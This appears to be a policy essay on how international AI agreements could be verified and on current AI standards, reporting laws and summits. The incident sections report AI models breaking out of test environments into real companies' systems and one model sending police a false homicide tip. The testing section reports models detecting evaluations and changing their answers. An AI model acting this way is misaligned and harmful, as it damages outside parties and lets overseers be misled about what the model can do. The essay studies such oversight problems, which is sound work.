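A group's rules have spread to outsiders more than once, though not always because the outsiders thought them fair. The FATF's standards spread beyond its members largely because countries feared a bad rating, despite complaints that its lists hurt poorer countries. Pressure can evidently spread rules without much legitimacy, at least where the group controls something outsiders need.

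The Antarctic Treaty spread with much less pressure. Twelve states signed it in 1959, banning military activity on the continent and setting aside their territorial disputes. More than 50 states now belong. A newcomer can earn a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica, as India and Brazil did in 1983. Malaysia, which led a UN campaign in the 1980s against what it saw as a rich countries' club, joined in 2011. The NPT has no comparable way for a non-nuclear member to gain the status of a nuclear one, and adding one would defeat its purpose.

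The Antarctic regime probably benefited from being open to new members, but also from how little they had to give up to join. Few of the later members had soldiers, mines or territorial claims in Antarctica.

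## Whether limits on AI could be verified

The Antarctic Treaty lets its voting members inspect any station on the continent, which is easy to accept because nobody keeps weapons there. AI developers and their governments have much more that they want to keep secret, and whether they could tolerate inspectors depends partly on what the inspectors would check.

### What an outsider could observe

An agreement on AI could limit the computing power used to train a model, what the finished model can do, how its developer manages safety, or what people use it for.

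Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips need large buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Most proposals therefore start with compute, meaning processing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect compute, governments can restrict access to it, and engineers can count it.

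To check safety practices, auditors could read a developer's test results, interview its staff and see whether it followed its own procedures. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release models. As with ICAO's audits, it would be easier to confirm that a procedure exists than that it works.

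Uses of AI are the hardest to observe. A sensor could tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25, but measuring a drone would not reveal how its software chooses targets. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says the methods of arms control do not cover that question.

### How large a training run is

Negotiators can state a limit on compute as a number of arithmetic operations:

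$$C = n \times r \times t$$

C is the total number of operations in the training run, n is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose an agreement covers runs of at least 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. A run at the threshold then takes about 69 million chip-hours. It would last 29 days with 100,000 chips and more than nine months with 10,000. It is hard to do that much computing without buying a lot of chips and electricity.

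But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that first required a run at the threshold would need only one-eighth as much compute three years later, and nobody would have to declare that smaller run. Developers can also add abilities after the main training. They can train a model further on new data, typically using less than 1 percent of the original compute, or use a large model to teach a smaller one. They can let a finished model work longer on each question, which needs no new training run.

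The parties could lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would then have to monitor more of the ordinary work done by universities and businesses. They would also have to agree on each change, and even the ozone regime's fast procedure normally takes a year.

### A reference agreement

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set size. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if it found discrepancies.

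This agreement would give warning but set no limits, so both countries could keep building larger models. Daley thinks both might want it if neither expects a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would gain too much from surprise to want it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this corresponds to a very large gain from cheating.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. In the example above, a run on 100,000 chips lasts 29 days, so a monthly check could miss it. If inspectors discovered the run afterwards, the developer might already have copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access.

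### Finding the chips

The secretariat would first need to know where the chips are. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips, so a registry could record each chip as it left the factory. Inspectors could then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one large one. But a registry that starts today would miss chips that companies have already bought, unless inspectors can find them. As in Iraq, the greatest danger would come from what the state had not declared.

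Chips could also help prove their location. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a server within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Replies to several servers would narrow the location. Researchers cited in the hardware study estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on each chip protecting the secret key that identifies it.

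### Checking what the chips did

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a job is AI training. In cooperative tests, it was right 95 percent of the time. At that accuracy, if a company ran 10,000 large jobs and ten were training runs it should have declared, the software would flag nine or ten of them but also wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

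Inspectors could instead add up chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If inspectors confirm that 60 million went to permitted work, the remaining 48 million are too few for the 69-million-hour run. But two such data centres would have 96 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the run if they can train a model together. The secretariat would therefore have to add up unexplained chip-hours across a country, and perhaps across several.

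Random sampling would reduce the number of chips that inspectors need to check. If a banned run needed at least 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, then by the IAEA's sampling formula, checking 24 chips would give a 90 percent chance of including one that took part. It would be much harder to establish that the chips' records can be trusted. One proposal is for developers to save the weights at intervals during training, so that a checker can repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it leads from one saved version to the next. The checker would have to do this in a data centre that both countries trust, because the weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

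### Chips that report on themselves

Some chips can already run approved code in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran, without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it had carried out a safety test or stayed below a compute limit. The hardware study concluded in April 2026 that the technology was not ready for this, partly because it did not yet work across the many chips that train a large model. Chips also have counters that record operations, but engineers designed these to find faults, not to prevent an owner from falsifying the records.

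The study argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with the IAEA's seals, since even a government would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture is more worrying because it could affect every chip. American and Chinese officials would presumably be reluctant to rely on monitoring hardware designed by the other country's companies.

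Some proposals would also let an outside authority slow down or disable chips remotely. That would give the countries that make the chips, above all the United States, a power over other states that the IAEA has never had over nuclear reactors. Many governments would reject it even if the engineering worked.

People can reveal things that chips cannot, such as a secret site or a project's purpose. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims. The cases of the defector Vladimir Pasechnik and the CIA's source in Taiwan support this view, but governments cannot count on such people coming forward in time.

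### Which methods are ready

The hardware study rates 20 mechanisms. These are the ones most relevant to the reference agreement:

| Method | What it could show | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a declared site | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' records | How much compute each customer used | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | That a large data centre is running | Usable now, as a rough guide |
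| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Near-term |
| Location by signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing it has done | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of training runs | That all parties agreed to a run | Speculative |

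Apart from inspection, the methods best suited to a treaty are mostly the least mature. The study cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work had started in April 2026, enough chips would be in use some time between late 2031 and 2034. The study suggests that chip manufacturing could become too dispersed to control by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are rough, and the ratings are one author's reading of published research.

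*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sounds more optimistic because it finds that states could verify many AI agreements today, but these are mainly agreements to share knowledge, chips or other resources. It finds that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This would involve installing special monitoring devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that all sides have checked. For AI-enabled weapons, the report predicts that verification will improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

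The Oxford report reaches these conclusions even though it assumes that developers can spread training across small data centres, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and spies use AI for secret work. Its answer on data centres is more convincing because it allows for these difficulties, though nobody has yet shown that the whole system works.

Scher and Thiergart likewise find that most methods need years of research, but they still think governments could verify many agreements soon with enough political will. Inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access, which is the hardest thing for rivals to grant. Governments could use the intrusive methods now, but most of the methods that would protect their secrets are still in development.

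The reports also disagree about particular methods. Scher and Thiergart see promise in restricting how much data can pass between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. The hardware study rates limits built into chips as speculative and warns that newer training methods need much less communication.

### How chips differ from plutonium

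Advanced chips and weapons-usable nuclear material are both scarce because making them requires expensive plants that few countries have. But radiation detectors at a border can help find plutonium, and they can't detect chips. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls as methods improve.

A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. The IAEA's accounts work because plutonium taken from a store is missing afterwards, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. They could ignore small boxes, but a model can leave a building through a cable. The largest models take up terabytes,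 however, which may make a theft easier to notice.

Private companies own much of the technology. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. The OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants, so private ownership does not rule out inspection. But AI companies may oppose inspections, as American drug companies opposed visits under the biological protocol, because training methods are a large part of what AI companies have to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) notes that a scheme suitable for road traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets.

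AI also changes much faster. The IAEA took six years after the Gulf War to produce the Additional Protocol. By the hardware study's figures, the compute used to train leading models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years.

Vaynman and Volpe's two characteristics help explain the political difficulty. They expected AI to be widely used and its military uses to be hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and they found agreements least likely for technologies with that combination. Daley thinks large data centres are a less extreme case. A data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces. Inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

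The Oxford report recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That would make civilian data centres safer to inspect, but it would not help inspectors rule out a banned run at a military site they are not allowed to enter.

### Testing what a model can do

An agreement could avoid the weaknesses of compute limits by limiting abilities directly, for example by banning models that can help make a biological weapon. Inspectors would then have to test the models, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that such testing differs fundamentally from nuclear inspection. An inspector can measure enriched uranium without being able to enrich it. But to find out whether a model can invent a new kind of cyberattack, a tester has to get the model to try and then recognise the attack, which may take as much skill as the developer has.

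This is less of a problem where answers are easy to check. A tester does not need to know how to break into a practice computer to see that a model has done it. But such a test can show only that the model has the ability, not that it lacks it. If the model fails, the tester may have asked in the wrong way, or somebody may later find a way to bring the ability out.

If a model fails all of 300 randomly chosen attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would succeed on less than 1 percent of similar attempts. A million such attempts could still produce nearly 10,000 successes. The estimate is also valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but research cited in the same paper found that leading models could detect tests with up to 80 percent accuracy and adjust their answers.

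Inspectors would also need to know that they were testing the model actually in use. Protected hardware could confirm that the weights match, which would prevent a developer from submitting a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might one day conduct the evaluation and report only the result. But both sides would first have to verify that system, which raises the same problem.

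### Better detection and more secrets

Daley accepts that new technology can let inspectors see more while intruding less, but argues that software good enough to spot a banned training run could also draw other conclusions from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

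In Coe and Vaynman's model, this could ruin a deal. In the earlier numerical example, suppose better software raises the chance of detecting a violation from 40 to 60 percent but also doubles, from 1 unit to 2, the amount that inspection would shift from state B to state A in a conflict. The deal is then no longer possible, despite the better monitoring.

Daley fears that this will become a cycle. A government worried about spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, and those increase the fear of spying.

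To slow the cycle, Daley proposes "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but this does not show that a whole inspection system could protect its data from a foreign intelligence service. And no filter could control what spies learn elsewhere and combine with the official reports.

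### How much certainty is enough

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear policy analysts Ankit Panda and James McKeon warn against demanding too much of verification, and argue that doing it well means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning. That is difficult because governments find it harder to dismiss an unlikely danger when its consequences would be terrible. American planners feared a Soviet first strike throughout the Cold War. In AI, the comparable fears are that a superintelligent system escapes control or that a rival crosses a crucial threshold first.

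If negotiators insist on a system that could detect every possible violation, they may reject one that would detect most of the serious ones. In Daley's example from the test-ban debate, a country could in theory muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed that possibility, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret. Both sides had real technical arguments, and choosing between them was as political as choosing between three inspections and seven.

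It is sensible to assume the worst when designing equipment, as the Oxford report does, but it would be a mistake to make perfect performance a condition of signing an agreement. Still, someone who believes that a single undetected training run could decide the future will not find a 90 percent chance of detection reassuring. Better monitoring cannot settle whether 90 percent is enough, because that depends on what a single training run could do.

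Panda and McKeon also complain that AI writers mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks activity within a state to make sure that a civilian programme stays civilian. Arms control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping to limits they have agreed with each other. Those checks can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 missile treaty, or entirely remote, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests.

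A proposed "IAEA for AI" could check how dozens of countries use their chips. But the IAEA does little to restrain the five recognised nuclear powers, and an AI agency would do little about competition between the United States and China unless both also accepted limits on themselves. New START is a closer model for such limits than the NPT.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A commentary from NIPP, an American defence think tank, says that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It adds that China is behind in important areas and would benefit if others slowed down while it tried to catch up. If American officials share that view, they have little reason to want an agreement, however well inspectors could verify it.

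*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks overlap, because a government that cannot find out what its own companies are training cannot make reliable declarations to anyone else.

Defenders of the nuclear analogy do not claim that AI and nuclear technology are alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many used nuclear history to identify policies that would not work for AI. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. By one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that preserved countries' current ranking in AI could fail for the same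 reason.

The comparison between nuclear and AI agreements is most useful on verification, because inspectors in both fields have to detect cheating without learning too much. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Krawec, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many depend on measuring nuclear material. Those that don't, such as analysing public information and collecting voluntary reports, are easier to apply to AI but are among the weaker tools.

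### Talks between the United States and China

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They scheduled the next exchange for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which don't mention limits on AI or inspections.

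The two announcements used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's announcement used "AI". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but in a treaty it could decide which systems the rules cover. The leaders also describe the danger differently. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control.

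Like Daley's reference agreement, the incident channel is meant to give warning. But each government decides what to report through the channel, and the other has no agreed way to check. The channel could help prevent a panic after an accident that both sides can see, though it is much less likely to reveal a training run that one of them wants to hide.

Scientists could test verification methods before governments agree on any limits. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades developing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI specialists to do the same in much shorter cycles. They might begin with unofficial or separate national exercises that measure what each method detects, how fast it works and which secrets it reveals.

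## International standards, reporting and review for AI

Governments have produced standards, reporting laws and scientific panels for AI, most of which rely on what companies disclose about themselves. They have not yet agreed on any limits on AI that inspectors could verify. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a global framework within a year.

### Standards and the European code

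The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct mistakes. National standards bodies vote on such standards. A company can pay a private auditor to certify that it follows them, but certification, like an ICAO audit, examines procedures more than results. ISO/IEC 42001 does not define a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model.

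The European Union's AI Act is binding and imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

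The code is partly a stopgap. A company is legally presumed to comply with the Act if it follows a formal European standard, but not if it follows the code. Europe's standards bodies started with high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and missed their original 2025 deadline.

Several governments also have institutes that test AI models. These institutes compare methods through an international network, but the network cannot make a developer submit a model.

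### What developers must report

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, developers have been able to complete a questionnaire about how they follow it, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers. Taking part is voluntary, nobody audits the answers, and poor answers carry no penalty. The framework therefore resembles the declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, though the public can read every report.

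American states have gone further than the G7. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

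New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

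The state fines are small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum European fine would be $600 million. The state laws may still work through embarrassment, lawsuits or investors' worries, but the fines alone give a large developer little reason to delay a profitable model.

### Scientific review

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter updates in between because the evidence was changing too quickly for a yearly report.

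The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, publish a summary of the evidence every year and do not cover military uses. In a November 2026 brief, the panel pointed out that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The panel encouraged countries to test models in their own languages.

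Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. The dialogue therefore lets many governments express their views, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who checks | After a breach | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
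| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies | Private auditors | Possible loss of certificate | Review at least every five years |
| EU AI Act and code | EU lawmakers, with experts drafting the code | European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | Code reviewed at least every two years |
| G7 framework | G7 governments and the OECD | Nobody independent | No penalty | Agreement among governments |
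| California's law | State legislature | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | New legislation, with yearly advice on definitions |
| New York's law | State legislature | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | New legislation |
| International AI Safety Report | No rules | Not applicable | Not applicable | New edition about once a year |
| UN panel and dialogue | No rules for developers | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yearly report and meeting |

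The scientific panels for the ozone layer report to governments that can use the findings to tighten a shared limit. AI has no such limit, so each government has to decide for itself how to respond to the AI panels' reports.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. But Anthropic took more than two months to discover it, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

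That was 81 days after the tip. If Anthropic needed more than two months to find the incident, at most 19 days passed between discovery and notification. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it applied, could have shortened only that period. A company cannot report an incident it does not know about, and a short deadline may even discourage it from looking.

The incident probably fell outside the reporting laws. California's definition covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and a serious incident under the European rules also involves major harm. A detection rule would have helped more. If developers had to check the records of every test with internet access within a week and report problems within three days, the police would have known within ten days.

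Minor incidents are worth reporting because a later one may be serious. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for this reason, and Guterres has called for more openness about near misses in AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Anthropic's own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes a model submitting "a sensitive form on a real website", but does not name any of the organisations affected. The company explains that some had asked not to be named and that details could expose weaknesses in their systems. The public learned about the murder tip because the police announced it. Confidential reporting to a regulator could deal with this problem, since the regulator would get the names and the public would get a summary.

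### Have the rules changed what developers do?

The best evidence that openness changes developers' conduct comes from voluntary disclosure. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic responded by searching its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

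This first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by an AI model, which found no further cases as serious.

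OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in that search. This supports both transparency and independent checking, but it is Anthropic's account of its own behaviour. It also does not show that reporting laws work, because Anthropic was responding to OpenAI and not to a legal deadline. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or may not have looked.

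The effect of the laws is harder to see. Many leading developers promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and several had done so before California required it, so the selection problem applies here too. The law may mainly stop companies from abandoning a practice they had already adopted, which would be useful but hard to measure. There is no good evidence yet that ISO/IEC 42001, the G7 questionnaire or the scientific reports have changed how developers train or release their models.

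*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes developers' voluntary commitments as what governs the most capable AI systems in practice. It also sets out a useful test of accountability, which is whether outsiders can observe a company's conduct, make it explain itself and impose consequences. The G7 framework meets only part of the first condition, while American regulation of AI medical devices meets all three, since the regulator reviews devices before sale, keeps a database of harmful events and can withdraw approval.

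### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

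In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish results that are not sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. The developers also agreed to build in ways of shutting down their models. But the text contains no deadlines. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep this promise without changing anything, and this part of the agreement has almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' terms.

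Governments published different versions of the text. The Dutch version lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it sets no shared limits on risk. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so it covers two of the leading American developers even without their government.

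Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles in return for market access. Trade restrictions helped bring countries into the Montreal Protocol, and Google and Meta would not want to lose their European customers. But a company can sign a vague declaration while changing almost nothing it does, so a market condition would change conduct only if the commitments were precise enough for somebody to tell when a company had broken them.

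### The UN call for a framework

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres spoke at a summit in Barbados that the UN had organised with the country's government. He called for a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight, as well as help for countries that cannot afford to put these into practice. He wanted governments to develop it within a year.

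At the 2026 General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In September, leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission had already gone further than the Paris Call by asking for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa among their countries, but the United States and China did not join.

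The United States and China matter more than the number of supporters, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the appointment of the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In September President Donald Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). China has shown more interest in new international bodies and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it might still refuse inspection of its own laboratories.

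A year is also very little time. ICAO took about 20 months to adopt one standard on tracking aircraft, even though it had an established procedure and there was broad agreement that the problem needed solving. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to keep up the pressure. Governments might manage a common format for incident reports within a year, since that requires little of them. Independent oversight of American and Chinese developers seems much less likely.

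### How quickly a rule goes out of date

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. Over *m* months, the time horizon grows by a factor of

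$$2^{m/3.6}$$

If the trend continued, the gaps between reviews would look like this:

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Time horizon at the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 86 hours |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 2,700 hours |
| 5 years | 16.7 | 2.8 million hours |

The last figure is about 1,400 years of full-time work, and is better read as a sign that nobody can forecast AI five years ahead than as a prediction. The trend may slow, and a longer time horizon on software tasks does not make a model more dangerous by the same factor. But even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow about 380-fold in five years. The NPT's members review their treaty every five years, and ISO reviews its standards at least that often. An AI rule reviewed on either schedule would stay in place long after the assumptions behind it had failed.

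Yearly reviews would be much better, though time horizons would still grow tenfold between them. More frequent reviews have drawbacks. Small countries have few experts to send, companies need time to comply, and auditors would struggle to check compliance with rules that change every few months.

### Keeping the rules current

Governments can fix the aim of an agreement and let a technical body update the details. The ozone treaty's adjustment rule does something similar. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature each year but cannot adopt them itself. The European approach is faster, but it gives more power to officials and their expert advisers, many of whom may have worked for the companies being regulated.

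The American medical device regulator lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that says how its AI device may change and how it will test the changes, so it does not need new approval for each one. This works for narrow products. As of early 2025, the regulator had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but none used generative AI, whose future behaviour is harder to specify.

If a rule expired after two years unless governments renewed it, they would have to reconsider it and could not leave an obsolete rule in place through neglect. But they might fail to agree on a replacement, as with New START, and any government that disliked the rule could wait for it to expire. Applying a stricter interim rule until they agreed on a new one would be safer, although governments would be less willing to sign up to that.

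A capability trigger takes effect when models reach a set level of capability, whatever the date. Suppose an agreement required extra safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 100 hours. Starting from 27 hours, that would take about seven months at the current pace measured by METR, or about 13 months if the time horizon doubled every seven months. In either case, the safeguards would apply at the intended level, even if nobody had predicted the pace correctly.

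The September call by some 20 countries includes a version of this idea, an institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds. But a meeting only starts a negotiation. If governments needed a year to agree on safeguards for 100-hour models, then at the current pace they would have to meet when models reached about 10 hours, which has already happened. A trigger is therefore much more useful if governments agree on the response in advance. It also needs tests that developers and their models cannot easily game, and designing them is one of the hard problems in verifying limits on AI.

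### One agency or many bodies

One argument for a single agency is that multiple bodies create confusion by defining incidents differently. A developer that has signed the European code, for example, must report the theft of a model's weights within five days, while California counts the same theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If one agency used a single definition, governments could compare incidents across countries and notice when several developers had the same problem.

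*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by experts working with the World Internet Conference in China, recommends a system centred on the UN for similar reasons. It warns that governance is fragmenting and notes that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. That increase partly reflects growing press coverage, because the incident database is built from news reports. The report's argument about unequal participation is stronger. Barbados cannot send specialists to every standards committee, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the November summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. Small states would find it easier to take part in one body than in many.

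Those who favor several bodies over a single agency reply that one agency could fail everywhere at once. A powerful member might block its decisions or cut its budget, as any permanent member of the Security Council can block action on biological weapons. With several bodies, California can pass a law while the federal government does nothing, and other states can copy the law if it works. Different testers may also catch different faults, provided they do not all rely on the same tests or the developer's own data.

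American courts show, on a small scale, a benefit and a drawback of letting each jurisdiction set its own rules. Some use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and each state decides whether to allow it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds that this variety protects the system, since no single failure can affect the whole country. It also finds that no body monitors the tools across states, and that the states do not share performance data or have a standard way to report errors. These are one researcher's judgments about much simpler software.

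Reporting seems to gain the most from being centralised, because a report from one country can warn all the others, while testing gains more from having several independent groups. Governments could start with a shared incident format and leave testing to existing institutes. Neither step would require a new agency, which would take time to create. The IAEA opened in July 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and at the current pace AI time horizons would double about 12 times in that period.
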